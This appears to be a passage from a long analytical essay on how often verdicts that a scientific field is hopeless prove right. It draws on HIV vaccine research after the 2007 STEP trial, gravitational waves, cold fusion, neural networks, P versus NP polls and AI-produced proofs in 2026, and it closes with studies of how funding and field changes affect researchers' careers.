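In February 2008 Ronald Desrosiers of Harvard told a conference that the NIH had lost its way. Fourteen prominent specialists wrote to Anthony Fauci with the same complaint. Fauci ran the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that funded most HIV vaccine research, so he largely decided what came next. He convened a summit near Washington on 25 March. The AIDS Healthcare Foundation made its call to suspend funding during the lunch break. Fauci told the summit that he would not stop or cut the funding, but he wanted to "turn the knob towards discovery", as Grant reported.

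The Independent published its poll a month later and reported that deep pessimism was spreading. But of the 36 people who compared their views with those of a year earlier, before STEP failed, 15 had become less optimistic, 19 felt about the same and two had become more optimistic. Much of the pessimism must have predated the trial. Hospital Pharmacy Europe presented the poll as support for the Foundation's call to stop, although most respondents had opposed moving the money.

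The most visible trial cancelled after STEP was PAVE 100, which was to test a vaccine from NIAID's own Vaccine Research Center. Like the STEP vaccine, it used adenovirus 5, but after a first injection of DNA. The trial was due to start within days of the STEP announcement, with 8,500 volunteers. Its planners cut it to 2,400, according to Scientific American's *NIH Official*, and restricted it to circumcised men without antibodies to adenovirus 5. An advisory group recommended the smaller version in May, as aidsmap's *Large HIV vaccine study will not go ahead* notes, but Fauci overruled it. On 17 July NIAID (2008) cancelled PAVE 100 and invited a proposal for a still smaller study, to test only whether the vaccine lowered the amount of virus in people who became infected.

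NIAID gave no total for the money it moved, so the amount is harder to establish. Its budget was flat, and inflation had cut the NIH's purchasing power by more than 13 percent since 2003, so it had to fund new research with money from existing programmes. Fauci and colleagues wrote that NIAID would redirect money from contracts that missed their milestones and discontinue some product development contracts. It would pay trial sites according to how much research they were doing, and encourage idle sites to study other kinds of prevention or treatment. It would also help new investigators win their first grants.

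The change was also smaller than the speeches suggested. In fiscal year 2007, before the summit, 47 percent of NIAID's grants to outside vaccine researchers had already gone to discovery, 11 percent to preclinical work and 38 percent to clinical research (AVAC, 2008, *The Search Must Continue*). AVAC, an organisation that campaigns for HIV prevention research, thought researchers should be asking which trials they would learn most from instead of arguing about trials versus basic science. NIAID kept its trial network, its large laboratory consortium and roughly $500 million a year of US government spending, and the RV144 trial continued.

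Richard Jefferys of Treatment Action Group, an AIDS research charity in New York, disagreed with the new direction and compared the summit to a Soviet show trial. In *A surreal, deeply troubling week for AIDS vaccine research*, he argued that basic scientists, frustrated by how few grants NIAID was funding, had used Merck's failure to claim money from human trials. He also pointed out that one of the critics, the immunologist Rafi Ahmed, had changed his story. Ahmed told the summit he had "cringed" on hearing of Merck's vaccine, but a little over a year earlier he had told Jefferys that he was optimistic about T-cell vaccines. Jefferys worked in vaccine advocacy and had his own loyalties, but he agreed that the pipeline needed trimming. He objected that the summit had dismissed the T-cell approach because one product had failed.

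HIV researchers had no better approach to switch to, as fusion researchers did in 1969 when they adopted the tokamak because another group's machine worked better. Their reorientation was mostly a decision to run fewer large trials until they understood more. The decision on PAVE 100 looks good in hindsight. A smaller trial of the same kind of vaccine, HVTN 505, began in 2009 and found no benefit, so NIAID got its answer with about 2,500 volunteers instead of 8,500. But the most influential result of the following years came from RV144, a large trial that its critics had expected to fail, and it revived interest in large trials. Three more followed, HVTN 702 in 2016, Imbokodo in 2017 and Mosaico in 2019, and all of them failed.

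### Vaccines given in stages

In 2009 researchers began to find many new broadly neutralising antibodies, some of them far more potent than those already known. One of the main searches, in which the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (IAVI) collected blood from some 1,800 infected people, had started in 2006, before the summit, so the discoveries cannot all be credited to that meeting.

Researchers next tested whether such antibodies can protect people. In two trials that reported in 2021, about 4,600 people received regular infusions of either an antibody called VRC01 or a placebo. The antibody did not significantly reduce infections overall, but it prevented about 75 percent of infections with the minority of strains most sensitive to it. Vaccine designers could use this result to estimate how much antibody of a given strength a person would need, which gave them a target.

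An ordinary vaccine does not produce these antibodies. The B cells that could make them are rare, perhaps one in 300,000 for antibodies like VRC01, and they need many specific mutations before their antibodies work. Designers have therefore divided the job into stages:

1. A first vaccine contains an engineered protein shaped to attract the rare B cells, which then multiply and begin to mutate.
2. One or more boosters, each a closer copy of the real spike, favour the cells whose mutations are heading the right way.
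3. A final booster, close to the natural spike, selects cells whose antibodies can block many strains.

In 2021 Scripps Research and IAVI announced that the first vaccine of such a series had activated the right kind of B cell in 35 of 36 volunteers. In May 2025 Science published results from the next step, which used messenger RNA to deliver the proteins. All 17 people who received both a first vaccine and a different booster developed the intended cells, and in more than 80 percent of them the cells had acquired several useful mutations. A second paper in the same journal reported that another starting vaccine, a modified copy of the whole spike, could also activate its target cells. In a trial published that July, 108 people received messenger RNA for versions of the spike. About 80 percent of those who received versions anchored to the cell surface made antibodies that neutralised the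 matching strain, compared with 4 percent of those who received an unanchored version. Some volunteers in these messenger RNA trials developed hives, which will be a problem for a vaccine that needs several injections.

Nobody has yet produced protective levels of broadly neutralising antibodies by giving volunteers the whole series. But the approach lets researchers check their progress more often. They can now measure how many people's rare B cells respond, how many useful mutations those cells have and what share of strains the antibodies block. Each measurement takes a few dozen volunteers and some months, whereas an efficacy trial takes thousands of volunteers and several years. A failure at any stage also shows researchers which protein to redesign.

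Researchers have good reason to be cautious about these interim measures. Merck's vaccine reliably produced T-cell responses, and the South African vaccine produced a stronger overall immune response than the Thai one, yet neither protected people from HIV. The new measures are better chosen because each stage is a necessary step towards an antibody already known to block HIV. But passing one stage can still leave the odds of success low. If success takes four stages, each with a 60 percent chance, the chance of completing all four is 13 percent, and passing the first raises it only to 22 percent.

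### How the field kept its people

Since 1999 the HIV Vaccine Trials Network has linked clinics, laboratories and statisticians so that each new trial did not have to start from nothing. After the STEP trial, its clinics needed other work. AVAC suggested studies of male circumcision, preventive drugs and tuberculosis vaccines, and some teams planned to take them on. AVAC doubted that this would be enough and warned that if no efficacy trial started for two or three years, the clinics might lose experienced staff and the relationships they had built with local communities.

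Laboratory scientists received unusually long grants. In 2005 the NIH set up a consortium led by Barton Haynes of Duke University, with up to $300 million over seven years. Haynes and Dennis Burton of Scripps Research led the two consortia that NIAID funded from 2019. Burton had worked on the project for nearly 15 years when Michigan Public (2025) reported its end. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation also provided long-term support, and by 2008 it had committed $273 million to its own collaboration, about $200 million of it for basic science and discovery.

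Consortia are better at retaining researchers than at helping them become independent. AVAC pointed out that consortia train young scientists well but give them no clear route to running their own laboratories. It also thought that young scientists might leave the field after seeing one failed trial set off a round of doomsday editorials. It proposed seven-year awards instead of the standard five-year ones. Testing whether longer grants keep people in risky fields would require career data, and the HIV consortia provide no comparison group.

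HIV vaccine research had the support of patients and their friends, which fusion research never had. The AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition (AVAC) was founded in 1995, and many advocates had lost people to AIDS. The Independent interviewed Winnie Sseruma, a Ugandan-born woman in London who had lived with HIV for nearly 20 years. She remembered people saying there was no hope of treatment, and later that treatment could never reach Africa. She thought giving up on a vaccine would repeat the same mistake.

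HIV vaccine research also helped the response to COVID-19. In 2020 the vaccine network and its sister network for HIV prevention quickly switched to testing COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine used another weakened cold virus, adenovirus 26. AVAC's list of HIV trials for April 2008 includes a first test of that virus as an HIV vaccine, in 48 Americans, starting the month after the summit. The virus later carried the HIV proteins in the Imbokodo and Mosaico trials, which failed. A funder looking only at HIV would call the adenovirus 26 programme a loss, although it helped produce a working COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody could have planned on that in 2008, but it is a reason to count other uses of a field's methods when judging its results.

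### Competition from preventive drugs

Esparza concluded from the history of the polio vaccine that other ways of preventing a disease can reduce interest in a vaccine. In 2008 the main alternatives for HIV were condoms, education and circumcision. Drugs have since become a much stronger alternative. Lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, has protected people far better than any HIV vaccine. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received it became infected. In a second trial, mostly of gay and bisexual men, two of the 2,179 people who received it did.

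Such drugs also make vaccines harder to test, because researchers have a duty to offer volunteers prevention that works. If 3 percent of people at risk become infected each year, a trial that needs 60 infections in its placebo group must follow 1,000 people in that group for two years. If they all also take a drug that prevents 96 percent of infections, the group must have 25,000 people. Mosaico's organisers dealt with this by enrolling people who had been offered preventive pills and did not want them. PrEPVacc tested vaccines and preventive pills in the same trial. As drugs improve, fewer people will be both at high risk and unprotected, and those who are may be the hardest to recruit.

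The case for a vaccine now depends mostly on cost and on how long protection lasts. Lenacapavir works only while people return for injections every six months and somebody pays for them. The first shipments of a generic version for prevention reached Zambia in November 2026, according to the newsletter *Global Health Watch*. In the same week UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme, warned that global progress against HIV was reversing. A vaccine that protects for many years would be very valuable if governments can't keep delivering existing drugs, but it would add much less than people would have guessed in 2008 if they can.

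### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

HIV vaccine research has depended heavily on one government. The United States provided roughly 80 percent of the world's funding in 2008. In 2022 the NIH alone spent nearly $600 million, or 81 percent of the total, according to AVAC figures cited in IAVI (2025). HIV vaccine researchers had no comparable second source, whereas fusion researchers had sponsors with different motives, some of whom stayed when others left.

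On 30 May 2025, two weeks after Science published the staged vaccine results, NIAID officials told Burton and Haynes that their consortia could not apply for renewal. Burton said the news "couldn't have happened at a worse time". Each consortium had received $129 million over seven years, or about $37 million a year for the two together. AVAC gives a higher figure for their combined annual funding, about $67 million, or some 10 percent of global spending on HIV vaccines. NIAID had also recently stopped funding three groups that test vaccines in monkeys, according to EATG's *‘Devastating.’ NIH cancels future funding plans for HIV vaccine consortia* (2025).

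The decision did not follow a scientific failure. Deccan Herald reported that NIH leaders had reviewed the consortia and did not support continuing them. A health department spokesman did not answer when asked who had made the decision, but called for an end to a "wasteful and inefficient model of health programming", according to a report reprinted by Progressive Charlestown (2025). In 2008, by contrast, a named official had listened to critics and advisers, published his reasons and kept the overall budget.

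The clinical trials also ran into trouble in 2026. The NIH funds four HIV trial networks, including the vaccine network, in seven-year cycles, and spends more than $300 million a year on them. Officials had promised to open applications for the next cycle by 25 August but missed the date. Hull reported that in September the NIH signed an agreement that could move significant NIAID research money to the Defense Department. In October, trials were paused if they had not enrolled anyone and would outlast the networks' current funding.

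The NIH did not explain the delay. Positively Aware's *HIV advocates sound alarm as NIH hits 'pause'* reported that the views of the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, worried some researchers. He favours "implementation science", research on getting existing drugs and tests to the people who need them. The NIH's new HIV research plan, published on 2 October, also emphasised this research, as did its *Implementation Science to Advance HIV Prevention, Treatment, and Care*, a call for large studies in American communities. Drugs as good as lenacapavir provide a serious argument for such studies, but that argument doesn't require stopping the trials that might produce the next generation of drugs and vaccines.

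Advocates petitioned Congress, and on 19 November some of them raised the matter with Bhattacharya in person. NIAID published the funding notices the next morning. Save HIV Funding's *ADVOCACY WIN* (2026) credits the campaign, though the timing alone cannot show that the campaign changed anyone's mind. According to Treatment Action Group's *TAG Scores a Big Win in Our Fight to Save AIDS Research* (2026), the notices cover the networks' leadership, laboratories, statisticians and clinics, and applications are due on 9 March 2027. The notices do not restore the two vaccine consortia.

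They also bar American grant holders from passing money to foreign partners. Treatment Action Group and Médecins Sans Frontières had already warned that US cuts threatened 39 research sites in South Africa. Vaccine trials need places where many people still catch HIV, and HVTN 702 and Imbokodo both recruited in southern Africa. Unless the NIH finds another way to pay clinics there, the vaccine network could have trouble running an efficacy trial even if it wins its renewal.

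## How often verdicts of hopelessness have been right

Fusion, Alzheimer's drugs and HIV vaccines are all unfinished, so their histories cannot show how often a verdict of "nearly hopeless" is right. Problems that have been more or less settled are more useful, particularly if their outcomes differ. Physicists detected gravitational waves after decades of doubt, and neural networks became the basis of modern AI after long periods out of fashion, but cold fusion has never worked.

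### Gravitational waves

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that violent events in space, such as collisions between black holes, send out ripples that slightly stretch and squeeze everything they pass through. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected them. He used aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne, and reported that one in Maryland and another near Chicago often vibrated at the same moment. To produce signals that strong, the galaxy would have had to turn matter into energy at a rate few astronomers could believe. By 1975 several other groups had built similar detectors and found nothing. Weber also reported simultaneous signals in his own data and those of a laboratory in Rochester, but critics pointed out that he had misaligned the two recordings by four hours.

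Harry Collins, a sociologist who began interviewing these physicists in 1972, thought the failed replications alone could not settle the matter. In *Gravity's Shadow* (2004) and earlier work he described an "experimenter's regress": physicists had to know whether there were waves to detect before they could tell whether a detector worked, but they needed a working detector to find out. Collins thought forceful critics such as Richard Garwin of IBM did much to turn opinion against Weber. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the critics had tested their detectors with artificial pulses of known energy. The clock error supports Franklin, because a method that finds signals where there cannot be any is faulty whether or not the waves exist.

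Weber kept his detectors running until he died in 2000. His colleagues were right about his claims, but anyone who concluded that the field was hopeless was wrong, and evidence against that conclusion came early. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered two dead stars orbiting each other. By 1979 Taylor's group had shown that the orbit was shrinking at about the rate Einstein's theory predicts for a pair losing energy to gravitational waves. From then on the main doubt was whether anyone could build a sensitive enough instrument. Rainer Weiss of MIT had already listed the sources of noise that would limit a detector using lasers to compare the lengths of two long arms, in 1972.

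Many astronomers still opposed LIGO, the pair of American detectors built on this principle, as an expensive gamble. In 2004 the bookmaker Ladbrokes offered 500 to 1 against a detection by 2010, and LIGO had found nothing by then. But its first detectors had reached the sensitivity their designers promised, and astronomers could estimate how much more an upgrade would need. This progress gave good reason to expect a detection, despite the years without one. The upgraded detectors recorded their first gravitational wave on 14 September 2015.

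### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two electrochemists, told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water using an electrode of palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium, and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Ordinary deuterium fusion would release about a trillion neutrons a second for every watt of heat, enough to kill anyone standing nearby, but they reported far fewer. Within months, groups at Caltech, MIT and the British laboratory at Harwell had looked for the effect without finding it. That November a US government panel advised against a special funding programme.

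Some laboratories reported extra heat, but none found a procedure that worked reliably for others. *Undead Science* (2002), by the sociologist Bart Simon, describes how a small community kept running experiments, publishing and holding conferences after almost everyone else considered the question closed. Outsiders stop repeating experiments once they consider a question closed, so the lack of independent confirmation gradually becomes weaker evidence against the claim. Google funded a new investigation, on which about 30 researchers spent some $10 million from 2015. In 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had seen no sign of the effect, but they had trouble loading the palladium with as much deuterium as believers say the effect requires, which gave believers a reason to discount the result.

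Weber's claims and the Utah claims both failed replication, and both had defenders who never gave up, so the persistence of a few able people is little help in judging whether a field is hopeless. But a difference between the two fields was already visible in 1990. A well-tested theory predicted gravitational waves, and astronomers had measured their effect on an orbit, so the research did not depend on Weber being right. Cold fusion rested entirely on the original claim, which conflicted with what physicists knew about fusion, and its supporters had no interim measure that improved as their equipment did.

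### Neural networks

A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, which proved that a simple type of network with one adjustable layer cannot do certain easy-sounding tasks. They also guessed that work on networks with several layers would be "sterile". Funders already preferred AI programs that followed explicit rules, and for more than a decade few people worked on networks.

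The theorem was correct, but the guess was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised an efficient way to train neural networks with several layers, and by the late 1990s networks were reading a good share of American bank cheques. Then they went out of fashion again, because rival methods did about as well on standard tests and were easier to analyse. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. They trained it on 1.2 million images using graphics processors, and its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

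In 2005, neural networks would have been harder to judge than either of the other cases. Other laboratories could reproduce the results, unlike those of cold fusion, and the cheque readers were a working product. Computing power and data were growing quickly, but nobody could calculate how much of either would be enough, whereas LIGO's engineers could calculate the sensitivity they needed. People writing grammar rules by hand for translation software could also have hoped that faster computers would rescue their approach, and they would have been disappointed.

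### Seventeen years of polls

Theoretical computer science is one of the few fields that have asked their members the same question often enough to show how such judgements change. The question, known as the P versus NP problem, is whether P, the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, equals NP, the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. For instance, it is easy to check that 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another, but nobody knows an efficient way to find such a group. If P equals NP, an efficient way exists. William Gasarch of the University of Maryland polled researchers about the problem three times, starting with Gasarch (2002), *The P=?NP Poll*, and compared all three polls in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

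| Poll published | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Other or no view | P ≠ NP among those who took a side | Expected an answer before 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 9% | 30% | 87% | 62% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 8% | 9% | 91% | 53% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 88% | 66% |

The rise from 61 to 88 percent looks like growing conviction, but among people who took a side the share hardly moved. What changed is that respondents stopped saying they didn't know. In 2019 the format encouraged this, because Gasarch had replaced free-form emails with an online form offering fixed choices. His respondents were also volunteers, and not the same people each time. Among those who had thought seriously about the problem, 99 percent believed P ≠ NP in 2019, according to Lipton (2024), in *Guess Which Way?*

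Most of the forecasts that can now be checked were too optimistic, as with fusion's target dates. In *The Status of the P versus NP Problem*, Fortnow (2009) recalls that when he began graduate school in the mid-1980s, many people expected the new study of circuits to settle the question soon. In a 2002 poll, 17 respondents predicted that it would be settled before 2020. They included Juris Hartmanis, one of the founders of the field, who said 2012, and the mathematician László Lovász, who said 2017. Stephen Fenner, who thought nobody would ever settle it, offered to bet $5,000 that it would stay open for five years, $1,000 for ten and $500 for twenty, and he would have won all three bets.

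The polls also distinguished belief in a statement from hope of proving it. In 2019 Gasarch asked those who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three respected theorists telling them that someone had settled the question, without saying which way. Of the 89 who answered, 17 switched to P = NP, presumably because a proof of P ≠ NP seemed so remote. Gasarch said he would have switched too.

### What changed in 2026

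At least two respondents to the 2019 poll thought AI would help settle P versus NP. Ryan Krusinga expected it to bring an answer sooner than most people thought, and Oliver Friedman predicted that a neural network would find a proof nobody could understand intuitively. The problem is still open, but AI has settled many others that experts had expected to take decades.

*Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on Gasarch and Lance Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in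 papers had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no more than four were solved in any single year. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs.

Gasarch was unusually open about what he expected. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026), he discusses a conjecture of Paul Erdős and Paul Turán about evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers. Mathematicians had proved the three-term case in 2020, and Gasarch thought people might manage four terms but nothing longer. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture for every length. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026), he scores his forecasts for the unique games conjecture, a central question about how well computers can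 approximate solutions to hard problems. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was too early. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but it took less than one.

Fortnow and Scott Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP, but they now disagree about whether a proof is near. Aaronson's view changed within days of 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that theorists had treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) notes that neither proof used geometric complexity theory, the research programme Ketan Mulmuley built to attack this question. Aaronson had feared years before, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, that Mulmuley was basically right about where the key insights would lie. The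 new result raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only from 95 to 96 percent.

The next day OpenAI released a proof that no method can multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) in fewer than about n^2.25 steps. It had already shown that about n^2.25 steps are enough, while the schoolbook method takes about n³. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. The result gave him, for the first time, a strong feeling that someone will prove P ≠ NP before long.

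In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years, and says he has given up predicting what it will prove next. He makes an exception for P versus NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), he repeats his long-held view that he will not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He argues that a proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and that nobody has a good approach. He compares using AI on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon.

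A reader named Patrick replied that someone could have said the same a few centuries ago about the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, because a proof must rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved it with methods that did not exist when Kepler posed it. The two November results support Patrick's point, since each also rules out an infinite range of methods. Fortnow's claim that nobody has an approach is a stronger argument, but Aaronson thought the same was true of matrix multiplication lower bounds until the proof appeared.

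### Why nobody can state a base rate

The cases above cannot show what share of problems judged nearly hopeless are solved within, say, thirty years, because people remember these cases for how they ended. Choosing five cases with three successes gives a rate of 60 percent, but choosing a different five could give anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

*Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton, 2019) describes how *New Scientist* used a small set of solved conjectures to estimate a roughly 50 percent chance that P versus NP would be resolved by 2024. Using only solved problems makes the wait look too short, because it leaves out the problems that are still open. Suppose mathematicians pose 100 conjectures in 1970 and by 2010 have solved 30 of them, after 20 years on average. A forecaster who looks only at those 30 will expect a conjecture to last about 20 years, although the other 70 have already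 lasted 40. In *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (Lipton, 2020), Lipton's co-author Kenneth Regan also argues that P versus NP has been open for so long that data on other conjectures can no longer predict its future.

Unusually, a success rate can be calculated for the results of 2026, but it depends on which list of problems is used. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a rate of 9 percent. Only 63 percent of those results settle the whole problem, so the rate for full solutions is about 6 percent. The same release included results on 90 of a list of 500 important problems, or 18 percent, and djbinder's list gives 32 percent over six months. None of these lists records which problems experts had thought hopeless.

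To measure how often these verdicts are right, someone would need to list problems from many fields, including obscure ones, before the outcomes were known. Experts would give each problem a chance of being solved by a fixed date, since a forecast without a date can never fail. Someone would then have to follow every problem to its date, including those everyone had abandoned. The 2008 poll of HIV researchers set a date, and the majority who expected no vaccine within ten years were right. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) comes close in one respect, because it fixes each edition of its list and keeps solved problems at their original ranks. But AI models rank the problems by importance, and ProofAtlas says the ranking is not a forecast.

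The sample would also have to be large. If experts called 20 problems nearly hopeless and all 20 stayed unsolved, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 60 failures out of 60, the limit would be about 5 percent. Even those figures assume that whether one problem gets solved is independent of the others, and in 2026 one tool solved many at once. On djbinder's list, mathematicians had solved fewer than one problem a year between 1992 and 2025. Anyone using that rate in early 2026 would have expected at most one solution in the next six months. No such record exists for alignment researchers' own odds.

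### Which signs were informative

Without a base rate, the best available guide is whether a field shows signs that are more common among successes than failures. These signs help less than people tend to assume. If 80 percent of the fields that eventually succeed show a certain sign, but 40 percent of those that fail show it too, seeing it should raise a 5 percent chance of success to only about 10 percent.

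Failed replications produced the quickest verdicts. They discredited Weber's gravitational-wave signals in about six years and the Utah cold fusion experiment in a few months, and both verdicts have held. But a failed replication is evidence against a particular claim, and it counts against the whole field only if the field has no other evidence to support it. Many fields judged nearly hopeless have no claim of success to replicate.

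An improving interim measure is more useful when someone can calculate how far it has to go. LIGO's sensitivity was such a measure, and so is the gain of a fusion plasma, at least for the physics. The immune responses that Merck's HIV vaccine produced were not, because nobody knew how strong a response would protect a person. In mathematics a partial result can serve the same purpose. Under the Riemann hypothesis, certain points, called zeros, all lie exactly on one line. For more than a century mathematicians could show only that the zeros lay within ½ of it. Then AI proved that the distance is at most ⅜. Tim Santens, a mathematician who responded to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought a result of this kind "complete science fiction". At the dinner the evening before the full proof, Aaronson cited the ⅜ result as a reason not to assume that a full proof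 was years away.

New tools overturned more of these verdicts than anything else did, but they are also the hardest sign to interpret in advance. Graphics processors were on sale for years before Hinton's students used them to win the contest. A tool's record on related problems, including its failures, is probably the best clue to what it will do next. In October, Fortnow pointed out in *Open No More* (2026) that AI had failed on more than 90 percent of the problems OpenAI gave it, and that none of its successes brought P versus NP any closer to a solution. The second point has been harder to defend since the VP ≠ VNP proofs in November.

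## What grant and career records show about recruitment and retention

A field that most people expect to fail still has to attract newcomers and keep its members. Grant agencies record who applied for money and who got it, and databases of papers show what each scientist published before and after. Economists have used both to follow thousands of researchers through a rejection, a change of subject or the death of a colleague. Nobody assigns scientists to such events at random, so the studies are only as reliable as the comparison groups they use to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

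### Recruiting with money

Alzheimer's research suddenly had money for newcomers in the 2010s. *Diversity, Discovery, and Aging Reimagined* (Kelley, 2022) reports that the budget of the National Institute on Aging, which leads this research at the NIH, tripled in the six years to 2022. The institute counted 860 awards to 695 investigators between 2015 and 2018. Thirty-eight percent of the investigators were new to Alzheimer's research, and 59 percent of the newcomers were already established in another field.

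These figures show that newcomers arrived, but not how many came because of the money, since every field gains some newcomers each year. If 30 percent of the investigators would have been new anyway, the extra money explains about 55 of the 264. To find out, the institute would need to know the share of newcomers before the increase, or in a similar field whose budget stayed flat. The count also doesn't show how much of their work people moved into the field. A cell biologist could count as new after adding an Alzheimer's experiment to an existing project or after giving up all other work. The count stops in 2018, so it cannot show how many stayed.

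Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied the effect of money using the NIH's targeted calls, which set aside funds for subjects the agency has chosen. He scored how much each call overlapped with each scientist's earlier papers, then estimated how that overlap and the money on offer affected the decision to apply. He could compare scientists whose earlier work overlapped to different degrees with the same call, and calls that offered different sums. His model also accounted for competition, because a call that offers more money attracts more rivals, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning.

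Myers found that a scientist would want about four times the expected funding to take on a topic one standard deviation further from earlier work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of his paper, which puts the increase at $1 million a year. One standard deviation isn't far. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers suggests that a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a close next project, and a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. If the estimate held at a larger scale, moving 100 laboratories that far would cost $100 million a year, about a sixth of what the NIH spent on HIV vaccines in 2022.

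Most people who answer a targeted call already work close to its subject. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to the call's subject had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. Money had a much smaller effect. Changing subjects is difficult partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000 and a scientist's training is specialised. Scientists may also prefer their own subject.

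Myers's estimate could be biased because the NIH doesn't choose the subjects of its calls at random. Staff told him they use calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. If scientists had avoided those subjects for other reasons, he would have overestimated how much money it ordinarily takes to get them to change direction. Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, often ones where the science looks promising, which would make his estimate too low.

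Myers's estimate covers the decision to apply, so it does not show whether people stay after the grant ends. According to the American Council on Science and Health, grants from these calls are typically worth $2 million to $3 million over four years, and Myers thinks lasting change would take much larger and more sustained investment. It is also unclear whether the calls are good value. According to the 2018 abstract, targeted and untargeted research had about the same costs and benefits. By 2020 Myers thought the higher productivity of the scientists who applied for targeted grants might more than offset the extra cost.

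### What a move costs the scientist

Even when funding persuades scientists to move to a new area, their papers there may be less likely to be highly cited. In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025, Ryan Hill, Carolyn Stein and colleagues compared the journals cited in each of millions of papers with those its authors had cited in their recent work. They treated less overlap as a bigger move. About 7 percent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most-cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with about 2 percent of those furthest from it. Patents showed a similar pattern, and the penalty for moving had grown over five decades.

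A simple comparison like this could mislead, because scientists whose work is going badly may be the ones who change subjects. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that pushed or pulled people into new subjects. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who had been building on it have a reason to change direction that has little to do with their ability. The COVID-19 pandemic drew many others into unfamiliar work. The researchers found the penalty in both cases.

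In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an independent reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the paper had not sufficiently explored the benefits of changing research direction. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as rewards that arrive later for people who change direction, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

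Citation counts can also understate a researcher's contribution to a nearly hopeless field. In Kitcher's model, a researcher who leaves a crowded approach for a neglected one can add a good deal to the field's chance of success. But few people will cite her, because few work on that approach. The pivot penalty is therefore good evidence of how much moving hurts a researcher's career, but much weaker evidence that the field would be better off if she stayed.

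Recruiting people before they have specialised may not avoid the penalty for changing discipline. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that PhD applicants from another discipline were already at a disadvantage, and that those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage at admission, though applicants who know such a person may also be better prepared in other ways. If the effect is real, a field could help newcomers cheaply by introducing them to people who can vouch for them, as alignment training programmes may do.

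Staying with the same work can also put researchers at a disadvantage. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied researchers during the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and found that those who stuck closely to their earlier work received fewer citations. Only about a fifth of this penalty was due to working on less popular topics, such as the kernel methods that neural networks displaced. Persistent scientists were cited less even than others who published on the same topic, in the same year and at the same venue.

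The two results can both be right. Hill and colleagues averaged over all of science, where most people who move leave behind knowledge that is still useful. After 2012, machine learning researchers could move to a method that clearly worked better, and much of what they knew was losing value. Fusion physicists were in a similar position in 1969, but HIV researchers in 2008 were not, so the pivot penalty is probably a better guide to what the HIV researchers faced.

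### When a star scientist dies

Several Alzheimer's researchers complained that the leaders of their field kept new ideas out. This is hard to test because leaders rarely step aside at random. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used leaders' deaths instead. From a list of 12,935 elite American life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

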